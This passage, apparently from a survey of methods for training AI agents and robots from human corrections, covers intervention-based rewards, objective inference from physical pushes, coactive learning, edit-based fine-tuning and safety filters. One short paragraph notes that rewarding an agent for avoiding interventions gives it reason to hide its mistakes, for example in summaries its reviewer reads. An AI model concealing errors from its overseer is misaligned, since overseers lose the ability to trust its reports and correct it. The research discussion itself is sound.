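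The gate is 1 when the robot needs an adjustment and 0 otherwise. For each task, a person supplied adjustments with a handheld controller during about eight to ten runs.

The researchers trained one version of the gate to recognise moments during a correction and another to recognise the five steps before a correction began. In ten new runs without a person, the first version never switched on, while the second switched on in all ten. This may be why the first version failed: a person correcting the robot moves it into positions it may never reach alone. The second version still didn't switch on every time it should have. On one task, it caught only 17 of 36 corrections that the researchers had kept out of its training.

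The arm has seven joints, so each adjustment is a list of seven numbers. People tended to move the joints together in a few fixed combinations. Two or three of these combinations accounted for 96.0% to 97.7% of the squared size of the corrections, depending on the task. Singh and colleagues let the robot explore only adjustments built from those combinations, and used the task reward to choose among them. The table gives successes out of 12 trials.

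| Task | Original policy | Copying the adjustments | Adjustments chosen by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying made the robot worse at stacking trays and barely helped with the cups. A movement that looks sensible at the time can still knock over something else, and copying doesn't account for that. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the copying version could adjust all seven joints freely, while the reward-trained version could adjust only in a few directions. When the researchers restricted the copying version to the same directions, its typical adjustment was still 3.7 times as large as the reward-trained version's. They compared this restricted version's movements but not its success rate.

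### Learning only from the fact that someone stepped in

RLIF goes further and uses the intervention itself as the reward signal, rather than treating the correction as the right answer. It gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step that led to an intervention and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to make interventions rarer. The reasoning is that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can fix it.

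Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers of varying skill. On a walking task, an overseer whose own control earned about 20% of the reference score trained an RLIF agent that scored 103%, while HG-DAgger reached 12%. They also proved that, under their assumptions, RLIF's guarantee is at least as good as DAgger's. RLIF's guarantee can depend on how well the overseer judges rather than on how well the overseer acts, as DAgger's does.

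This advantage requires well-timed interventions. On a pen-rotation task, RLIF's average score fell from 77.8 to 35.1 when interventions came at random. The simulated overseers in the main tests also judged the agent with a value function that could be much better than their own control. HG-DAgger's overseers didn't have this help and stepped in when their own action differed enough from the agent's. But RLIF also worked with a person overseeing a physical robot, which learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes.

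People don't seem to time their interventions the way those simulations assume. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not the person intervened, but people stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress. Blaming the last action may therefore miss the actual mistake.

In a further experiment, four people trained robots on two simulated tasks using six methods. RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed, HG-DAgger had some success, and Q-OIL did best. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that simulated overseers had made RLIF look more practical than it is.

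Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. The steps before a correction were especially useful for predicting when someone would intervene, while the corrections revealed more about the person's goal.

As Langlois and Everitt describe, rewarding an agent for avoiding interventions also gives it a reason to hide its mistakes. A software agent that writes the summary its reviewer reads has much more chance to do this than a robot arm on a table in front of its operator, which can hide little.

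### Correcting one step of reasoning

Language models have a similar credit problem when they reason in many steps. Training often scores only the final answer, so one bad step can count against all the good steps around it. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a model its own failed attempt and a reference solution, then have it find its first wrong step and write a replacement for that step alone. Checking work against a solution is easier than solving the problem, so even a small model with four billion parameters can do this for problems it has never solved.

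The researchers tried this on 334 mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times each. When the model continued from its original wrong step, it reached the right answer in 0.07% of attempts. Continuing from the replacement raised this to 1.56%, and the number of problems it solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. The model solved 47 problems when it wrote the replacements without seeing a reference solution.

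Yang and colleagues then tested which parts of the corrected attempt the model should copy, using 235 problems:

| What the model copied | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The steps before the error and the corrected step | 202 |
| The corrected step only | 162 |
| The steps before, the corrected step and the rest of the solution | 111 |

The earlier steps help because a correction is useful only if the model reaches the point where the correction applies. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying the rest of the solution hurts because it narrows what the model tries next. After this training and a round of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems had risen by nearly 14%.

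HABC gives the steps before a correction no credit, while InT trains the model to repeat them. InT can do this because it has a reference solution, which helps it find where the reasoning first went wrong. A person watching a robot usually knows that something has gone wrong but not at which step. Someone reviewing payments can find the error more easily if they can compare each field with the invoice.

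### When the overseer is wrong

DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so it is weak if the expert is poor. Real corrections are often mediocre. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations, as judged by a well-trained reference policy. The robots' final policies also often favored a different action that was at least as good, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that has to copy the person while learning its own method may end up switching between the two.

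One reply is that the correction shows only that the overseer preferred the edited action to the agent's plan, not that it was the best action available. The paired training used by Jiang and colleagues and the analysis by Wang and Fitzgerald rely only on this weaker claim.

Another reply is to use corrections to guide early learning but let the task reward determine the final policy. Q-OIL's bonus shrinks as corrections become rarer, so a person's bad habits should not limit the final policy. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on a task where a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. A method that combined copying with reinforcement learning but had no bonus never completed the task.

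This second reply works only if there is a reliable reward. A robot can often tell whether a bottle is in a pocket, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months. In the meantime, copying an imperfect reviewer's edits may be the best option.

### What a copied edit leaves out

An agent that copies a correction also doesn't learn the reason for it. The overseer's $6,000 could reflect a discount, a spending limit or a first instalment, each of which calls for a different payment on the next invoice. The reason may not be in the agent's records. Kelly and colleagues note that a human expert has many sources of information that the learner lacks. If the overseer heard about a discount by phone, an agent that copies the edit may learn to underpay other suppliers.

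More corrections in varied situations can rule out the wrong explanations, but they take a lot of people's time. In November 2026, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, tried asking for the reason instead. A person takes over from the robot, corrects it, and adds a short description such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model that handles both images and text turns the movement and the description into a rule with this form:

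cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, for example while the robot is placing the mug. The correction term measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule, such as how far the mug is tilting. The task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ sets that term's weight.

OopsieRecover then checks the rule against the recording. The rule should penalize the robot's actions before the takeover more than the person's actions afterwards, and it should have triggered before the person stepped in. If it fails either check, the model revises it. When the rule later triggers during a task, the robot's original policy generates several possible movements, the system predicts where each would move the relevant objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest penalty.

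The researchers collected five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Copying them with a version of HG-DAgger raised success by 40% when the robot started from the same position in the same scene, but that improvement, unlike OopsieRecover's, did not carry over to new positions or new kitchens. In another test, OopsieRecover learned from one correction not to hit the steam handle of a coffee machine, and then prevented that collision in all ten new scenes. On a real robot, its average task progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

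OopsieRecover had more to learn from than the copying method, which received the movements but not the descriptions. OopsieRecover's rules cover only where things are and how they move, so they can't directly express how hard to grip an egg. The checks also can't guarantee that a rule captures what the person meant, because several rules may fit the same few corrections. For example, a rule that caps payments at $6,000 would fit the overseer's edit as well as one that applies a discount.

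## Inferring the reason: the correction as evidence of what the overseer wants

An agent can copy the overseer's $6,000 without deciding whether it reflects a spending cap or a one-off discount. Some researchers think the agent should work out the reason, so they have it treat an edit as evidence and infer which goals would have led the overseer to make it. If the overseer had also cut bills of $7,500 and $12,000 to exactly $6,000, a cap would be much more likely, because three discounts would rarely produce the same figure. The agent could then propose $6,000 for a $20,000 bill, even though nobody had corrected a bill of that size.

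The idea developed in work on robots that share a space with people. Many robot arms use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it returns to that path after a person pushes it aside and lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. The arm rises again whenever the person stops pushing it down, so they have to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should treat the push as evidence that it has the wrong objective and change how it does the rest of the task.

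### A model of the person who corrects

To interpret a push, the robot needs some idea of how people choose their pushes. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person judges the robot's behaviour by a few features of the task, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight, θ, that says how much it matters:

reward = θ₁ × closeness to the table + θ₂ × uprightness − λ × effort²

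Effort is the force the person has to apply, and λ sets how much they mind applying it. The robot is given the features but has to infer the weights. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and produces the behaviour.

People don't always choose the best correction, so the model gives each one a probability:

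probability of a correction ∝ exp(reward of the corrected behaviour − cost of the effort)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If one correction scores one point higher than another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Someone who pushes hard probably cares a lot about what the push changed. A person may leave a small fault uncorrected because fixing it isn't worth the effort.

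### From a push to new weights

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the full calculation for getting from a momentary push to a whole path. The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed and moving the points near the push along with it. It then treats the bent path as the one the person intended.

Let Φ(path) be the list of feature scores for a path. For any set of weights θ, the bent path is better than the planned one by

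θ · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the change in its feature and adding up the results. The exact probability of the push would require comparing the bent path with every other path the person might have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues use an approximation that compares it only with the planned path. They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the ones the robot started with. For a single push, the best estimate is the θ that maximizes

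θ · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)) − (θ − starting weights)² / 2α

The person's effort has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. At the maximum the slope is zero:

(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)) − (θ − starting weights) / α = 0

Rearranging this gives the update, which the robot applies again at each later push:

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

A feature's weight goes up if the feature scores higher on the bent path and down if it scores lower. The constant α sets the size of the change.

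Suppose the robot gives closeness to the table a weight of 0 and uprightness a weight of 1, and α is 1. It also prefers short paths, with a fixed weight. Its planned path scores 0.2 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness. The person pushes the arm down, which raises the path's closeness score to 0.7 and leaves its uprightness score at 0.9. The weight on closeness rises to 0.5, and uprightness stays at 1. The robot then keeps the cup low for the rest of the trip. As Losey and colleagues point out, it would also keep the cup low over a second table, where nobody had pushed it.

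A correction does less if the robot only bends its path and doesn't learn from it. Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that carried coffee over the user's laptop. When the robot updated its weights, it was avoiding the laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections, and the simulated person had to work harder.

If nobody pushes, the bent path and the planned path are the same, so the weights don't change. Under this update, the lack of a push provides no information, which is one way to interpret the overseer leaving the account number alone. Under the full model, it would be evidence that the person is probably fairly content, since they could easily have pushed and didn't.

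The robot also plans each path as if no one will push it again. Losey and colleagues do this so that it never relies on a person's help to finish the task. Planning this way also gives the robot no reason to attract or avoid pushes. The effect is similar to that of the learners that ignore corrections, except that this robot still changes its behaviour after each push.

### Ten people and a robot arm

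Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint robot arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, lifted it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. The researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that used only impedance control.

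People pushed the learning robot for less time and with less total force, and it followed the desired path more closely. They also rated both robots from 1 to 7, with higher scores better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

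The learning robot was no more predictable. One participant felt that a hard enough push sometimes put it into a different mode. A robot that replans everything after a push may change parts of its movement that the person didn't want changed, unlike a robot that responds like a spring.

The tasks were also easy to interpret. Each had only one weight to learn, so the robot couldn't blame the wrong feature.

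### Pushes that change too much

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly one way, so someone who lowers the cup may also tip it. If the bent path in the example scored 0.7 for closeness but 0.6 for uprightness, the update would raise the closeness weight by 0.5 and lower the uprightness weight by 0.3. The robot would then give less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling, and the person would have to correct that too.

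Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that weight. The table shows what happens to the weights on closeness and uprightness, which start at 0 and 1:

| Push | Change in closeness | Change in uprightness | Weights if both are updated | Weights if one is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cup cleanly | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
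| Lowers it and tips it a little | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Tips it more than it lowers it | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0 and 0.7 |

In the last row, the remedy backfires. The robot learns the accident and ignores what the person meant.

In simulation, a clumsy person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught the arm two tasks. In the first it only carried the cup too high, and in the second it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time protected the angle weight, but the height weight ended up less accurate than when the robot updated every weight.

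On both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot moved its weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants also thought it misread them less and left them less to undo. But they didn't push for significantly less time or with significantly less force, and the robots' paths were about equally good overall. The researchers had told participants how each robot would interpret their pushes, which a member of the public might not know.

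Some pushes only repair the side effects of earlier ones. The basic update treats every push as separate evidence, so it would learn from both the side effect and the repair. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets a series of pushes together.

An overseer who edits a tool call can change the amount without changing the account number, so such accidents are rarer in software. The reason for an edit can still be ambiguous, as it was for the $6,000 payment.

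### Reasons the agent has never heard of

All of this assumes that the overseer's reason is one of the agent's features. Suppose the overseer cut a payment because a third of the goods arrived broken, but the payments agent has no feature for damaged goods. The update will still change some weight, perhaps the one for small payments in general, and the agent will underpay suppliers whose goods were fine.

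Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because such methods estimate which of the robot's hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. In later work, Bobu and colleagues have the robot check how well its best hypothesis explains a correction, and learn less from the correction if the fit is poor. The robot can also ask the person to teach it the feature missing from its hypotheses.

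Losey and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used only two or three features, all easy for people to understand, and that real tasks have many more.

### An edit that is better but not the best

Copying an edit makes sense if the edit is the right answer. Interpreting it requires only the weaker assumption that the overseer improved the agent's action. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) shows how much an agent can learn from that assumption alone.

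In coactive learning, a system proposes something, the user returns an improved version, and the system learns from the difference. The improved version doesn't have to be close to ideal. A user who corrects a few words of a machine translation hasn't written the best translation. Even a click can count as an edit. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks B and D, they would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C.

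The quality of an edit depends on how much of the possible improvement it makes:

improvement from the edit ≥ α × (improvement that was possible) − ξ

Here α, between 0 and 1, is different from the robot's α. If a proposal is worth 0.4 to the user and the best possible one is worth 0.9, an α of 0.2 means the edited version must be worth at least 0.5. The term ξ covers edits that fall short of this, including edits that make the proposal worse.

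The learning rule is almost the same as the robot arm's. The system scores each option by a weighted sum of features and proposes the highest-scoring one. After an edit, it adds the features of the edited version to its weights and subtracts those of its own proposal.

Regret is how much better the best option would have been than the one the system proposed, as judged by the user's true preferences. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds,

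average regret ≤ (average ξ) / α + 2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of an option's list of features and ‖w‖ is the length of the user's true list of weights. The proof compares two ways of measuring the system's progress:

1. The system always proposes the option that its current weights rate highest. Each edit therefore moves the weights towards something they rated no higher, which keeps their length below 2R√T.
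2. Every improvement also moves the weights in the direction of the user's true weights. Because their length is limited, the improvements from all the edits can add up to at most 2R‖w‖√T.
3. If ξ is zero, each edit makes up at least a fraction α of what was missing, so the total missing is at most 1/α times that sum. Dividing by T gives the average.

Suppose R and ‖w‖ are both 1, so the regret in one round can't exceed 2. If every edit makes at least half the possible improvement, average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. If edits make only a tenth of the possible improvement, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.2. Average regret still approaches zero, but more slowly. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even when every edit is perfect.

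This guarantee differs from DAgger's, which is relative to the expert's own performance. Coactive learning measures the agent against what the overseer would most prefer, so the agent can end up proposing something better than anything the overseer wrote.

The guarantee depends on the overseer noticing mistakes. If they leave a bad proposal unchanged, the improvement is zero, and the whole gap enters the bound through ξ. An overseer who never checks account numbers gives the agent no way to learn about them. The proof also assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and stay the same over time.

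Individual edits can be unreliable, as long as the edits are good enough on average. The bound then applies to expected regret. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a similar result for people who correct the paths of robot arms.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their main assumption using records of 16 students who had searched Google for the answers to ten questions. For each search, they moved the pages the student had clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors judged how relevant the pages were. The new order was better for about 60% of the searches and worse for about 10%. In most of the others, the clicks hadn't changed the order. The pattern was similar for students who had unknowingly received their results in reverse order.

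### What the moment of stepping in adds

The discussion so far uses how a person changed the agent's behaviour, but when they stepped in is also a clue. Suppose a robot is carrying a block towards the wrong hole in a board with four holes. The person may not notice for some time if the right hole is next to that one, but the movement looks wrong early on if the right hole is at the other end of the board.

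*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, February 2026) tested whether a robot can use the timing of a person's corrections to help infer their goal. The data came from 120 people who each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to put a shape into the hole of the matching colour. The robot often aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour, and the participants made 3,585 corrections. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

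The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would step in, based on seven features of the robot's movement. It did better than the usual assumption that people respond only to how inefficient the path has become. They then combined the timing with the push itself to estimate the goal:

probability of a goal ∝ (probability of stepping in at that moment, given the goal)^0.8 × (probability of that push, given the goal)^0.2

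Timing helped when the robot could use only the start of the correction (where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it). For corrections made in the first 90% of the planned movement, combining timing with the start of the correction gave an estimate closer to the true goal than using either alone. When the researchers included later corrections, timing made the estimate worse. People who step in that late usually grab the gripper close to the hole, so its position already reveals the goal.

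Timing added nothing once the correction was over, because people let go of the gripper almost exactly where the block belonged. Timing therefore only helps the robot infer the target sooner, which could let it help finish a movement that the person has only begun.

People's expectations of the robot also affect when they step in. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent. A robot that ignores this could mistake a change in the person's expectations for a change in their goal.

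### Corrections as a series of preferences

Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections from the same experiment, all made in the first 90% of the movement. They turned each correction into a set of comparisons and trained a value function (here, a score for how good the person thinks a situation is) to agree with those comparisons. Some comparisons rank the corrected movement above the one it replaced, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Others cover the time before the person stepped in. For these, the researchers assumed in one version that the person's opinion fell at every step until the intervention, and in another that it rose to a peak and then fell.

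The researchers used the scores to infer the person's goal and to predict how soon the person would step in. Lower numbers are better in every column, and a goal error of 0 would be a perfect match. The prediction errors are for the flexible scores.

| Comparisons used | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, flexible score | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected movement better as a whole | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
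| Corrected movement better at each point | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Opinion falls until the person steps in | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Opinion rises, then falls | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The weighted sums did badly with every kind of comparison. The flexible scores came from small neural networks, which can represent features that matter only in combination. The weighted sums' poor results are a reason for caution about the update for robot arms and the coactive guarantee, which both assume a weighted sum, although the features and task here were different.

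A model that kept two scores, one for the steps before the intervention and one for the correction, did about as well on both tests as the best single score. It also worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on. When the researchers shuffled the order of the scores, its predictions of when people would step in got worse, so the model was using changes in opinion and not just how low opinion was.

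These results have two limitations. The training program had access to the true goal of each movement, which a robot at work would not have. No robot has yet acted on these scores, so it is unknown whether using them would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### Writing the reason down

With text, the features are much harder to list in advance. An editor may want shorter sentences, a warmer greeting or fewer adjectives. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model describe the reason in words instead. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives a user's edits and that the preference depends on the kind of document. Their algorithm for it, CIPHER, works as follows:

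1. When a new document arrives, find the most similar earlier ones and the preferences inferred from them.
2. Combine those preferences into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and add it to the model's instructions.
3. Write the text and let the user edit it.
4. If the user changed very little, store the same description again. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would explain the edits, and store the answer.

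The model itself isn't retrained. This keeps the cost down when there are many users, and it avoids undoing the safety testing that the model went through before release. (The alternative is to train the model on pairs of original and edited text.)

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 played both the writer and the user, and the user had a different hidden preference for each type of document. The table gives the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user had to insert, delete or replace.

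| What the writer used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five similar past preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. A version with a different measure of document similarity cut it by 73% for emails. Stating the reason worked better than showing the model the past edits, at least in this test.

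The second row shows the danger of inferring a reason too broadly. Using a single preference for everything made the summaries worse than no learning. A user who wants news stories retold for young children doesn't want the same style for a research paper, and a single preference can't represent that difference. An agent that treated the $6,000 payment as a rule for every supplier would make the same mistake.

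The reasons CIPHER inferred were often wrong too. For summaries, its description was closer to the user's true preference than to any of the other four only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The last row of the table shows how much editing a correct description would have saved. CIPHER used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer model might achieve much of that saving.

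The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73.3% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. In another test, three people edited summaries to fit a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written from that preference.

One advantage of a written preference over a list of weights is that the user can read and fix it. If the payments agent had stored "never pay more than $6,000 at once", the overseer could replace it with "this supplier gave us a discount in March". Gao and colleagues suggest this use but did not test whether people would make the effort.

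## What decides between these ways of giving credit

An agent can learn from a corrected action by crediting the action it proposed, crediting the one that took effect, copying the edit, or working out the reason for it. Each approach depends on assumptions about the overseer, and experiments bear on two of these assumptions. One is that a correction fixes everything wrong with the action. Copying works well if that is true and badly otherwise. The other is that someone will still be correcting the agent after training. An agent that has only acted with an overseer correcting it may have learned things that are no longer true without one.

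### Three lessons from one log

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, take up the question of completeness. They start from the log of a writing assistant, in which each entry holds a request, the assistant's draft and the user's edited version. A developer can train a model on the same entry in three ways:

- The edited version is a right answer, and the model learns to produce it.
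- The edited version is better than the draft, and the model learns to prefer it.
- The amount of editing is a cost, and the model learns to write drafts that need less of it.

For the preference, they use DPO, the method that Nath and colleagues tested on group conversations. It tries to increase this margin:

margin = β × (rise in the log-probability of the edited version − rise in the log-probability of the draft)

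Both rises are relative to the model before training, and β is a constant.

The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. Copying reinforces the whole draft. The preference method compares the draft with itself, so the margin is always zero and the model learns nothing. The method that penalizes edits gives the draft a penalty of zero, which is the best possible score.

For the payment that went to the wrong account, training the agent to copy the edited call would reinforce the wrong account number. Training on a preference for the edited call over the original would give the agent little reason to favour or avoid that number, since it appears in both. Scoring the original call by how many characters were changed would make it look nearly perfect, because the overseer changed only one digit.

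### What the theory assumes about users

To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to edit in the right direction. For any two versions A and B of a text,

(chance of editing A into B) / (chance of editing B into A) = (ideal probability of B) / (ideal probability of A)

If an ideal assistant would write B three times as often as A, users are three times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A. Users can still make a draft worse, but they improve it more often. The researchers also assume that, for any draft, the user has at least a chance γ of turning it into the best possible version.

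It follows that edited texts are closer to the ideal than drafts are:

distance of edited texts from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from the ideal

Suppose the drafts are 0.6 from the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, the edited texts are at most 0.06 away. If γ is 0.1, they could be as much as 0.54 away, and in that case a model that copied them perfectly would be only slightly better than the one that wrote the drafts.

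There is one theorem for each method:

- Copying leaves an error that more data can't remove. The error is small if users often finish the job or if the drafts were already good.
- Preference training has no such leftover error, because it needs only the direction of each edit. It may need a lot of data if the logged drafts and edits don't cover the differences that matter.
- Training on cost has no leftover error either. It needs the least data when the amount of editing is easy to predict and the original model already writes good versions fairly often.

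Incomplete edits do less harm if there are more rounds. In the theory, a model that wrote new drafts each round and copied the edits to them perfectly would get closer to the ideal each time. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds would reduce the distance from 0.6 to about 0.2.

In these theorems, the ideal assistant stays fairly close to the original model and writes drafts that people edit little. A mistake that no one notices therefore does not count against the assistant. None of the three methods would learn to fix an account number that the overseer never checks, however complete the overseer's other edits are.

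### Users who fix everything and users who fix some things

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on the summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues had built for CIPHER, again with a language model playing a user who had hidden preferences. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy all of them. A "weak" user had the same preferred final text but picked only a few preferences to satisfy in each edit.

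The assistant was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, then trained separate models on each set. They tested every model on 200 new documents with a strong user. The scores below are the average number of changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A score above 1 means the user made more changes than the draft had words.

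| Training | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

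As the theory predicts, copying nearly halved the editing of summaries when the training edits were complete but barely helped when they were partial. The difference was smaller for emails, where the original drafts were already closer to what users wanted.

The results for preference training are more mixed. With weak-user data, it clearly beat copying on emails. On summaries, its lead was within the variation between runs and disappeared when a different language model simulated the test user (0.78 for preferences and 0.77 for copying). With strong-user data, preference training made summaries worse than no training did, but it still beat copying on emails. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition. Some of the bad scores may reflect that instability rather than a fault in treating edits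 as preferences.

Combining methods helped more than choosing the best one. Training on both objectives at once gave by far the best summaries, but on weak-user emails it did little better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they balanced the two objectives badly for those emails.

Their other combination keeps several trained models and picks one for each new document. It chooses the model with the lowest value of

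average editing so far − α × √(log t / number of times used)

where t counts the documents and α is a constant. The subtracted term gives rarely used models a chance to prove themselves. This method was never the best in the first test, since it spends some documents on worse models, but it was never far behind. Its largest gap to the best method was about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for copying and 0.87 for preferences. That makes it attractive to a developer who doesn't know how thorough the users are. The researchers did not test training on cost, which they found hard to implement, so only two of the three theorems have any experimental support.

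### How complete people's edits are

Simulated users can't show how complete real edits are, because the researchers decided in advance how complete the simulated edits would be. Misra and colleagues argue that people's edits should be reasonably good because they need the result for their own work. But someone who needs a result may stop editing as soon as it is good enough. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

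The best records of real edits come from programming. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked what 1,141 developers did with AI-suggested code after accepting it. Most either kept a suggestion almost whole or removed it completely. They abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases the developer had written less than 5% of the final code.

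Removing a code suggestion is closer to a veto than to an edit. A model trained to imitate the removal would learn to write nothing, although the developer probably wanted different code. Treating the removal as a preference would be a little more accurate, since it would record only that the developer preferred no code to the suggested code.

An edit can also be incomplete because the log recorded it before the developer had finished. The typical suggestion in this study went through four saved versions over about 50 minutes, and 56% of the saved edits changed what the code did. Liang and colleagues gave language models a suggestion and the developer's first edit, and asked them to predict the final code. This was difficult for the models. Large general models best captured what developers were trying to do, but they often changed too much or undid the developer's own edit. Methods that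 infer a person's goal from one correction may therefore misread it. However, the study scored predictions mostly by their similarity to the final text, so code that would have worked could still score badly.

The pattern is similar for coding agents, which write more code at a time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the version the developer saved to the project, and people deleted 29.8%. The agents' own rewrites and people's direct changes made up the rest, about a tenth.

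Users in these sessions made many corrections without editing the code. They objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns, often by telling it what was wrong, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A developer who trained only on edited code would miss most of these corrections.

These developers behaved more like weak users than strong ones, which is evidence against treating every edit as the right answer. But code is a special case because developers can easily delete it and ask again. An accountant checking a payment has only a few fields to compare with the invoice, and may well correct every error.

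### When the filter stays

Most research on whether corrections will continue after training has involved robots and automatic filters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three arrangements. A developer can add a filter only after training, use it during training, or also train the policy to propose actions that the filter would accept. The textbook warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to rely on it.

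That reliance is harmless if the filter is permanent. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers this case, since it compares policies that still run through the filter. Practising with the filter also helps the agent. An agent that first encounters the filter after training may keep proposing actions that the filter has to change, as a driver might steer against an unfamiliar lane-keeping system.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both the advantage and the reliance. A simulated drone had to track a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area. They trained some policies without a filter and others with a filter, a penalty for corrections and a safe starting position for each attempt. The training record stored the proposed action, as their on-policy algorithm requires.

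The researchers then tested each policy with the filter on and off. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
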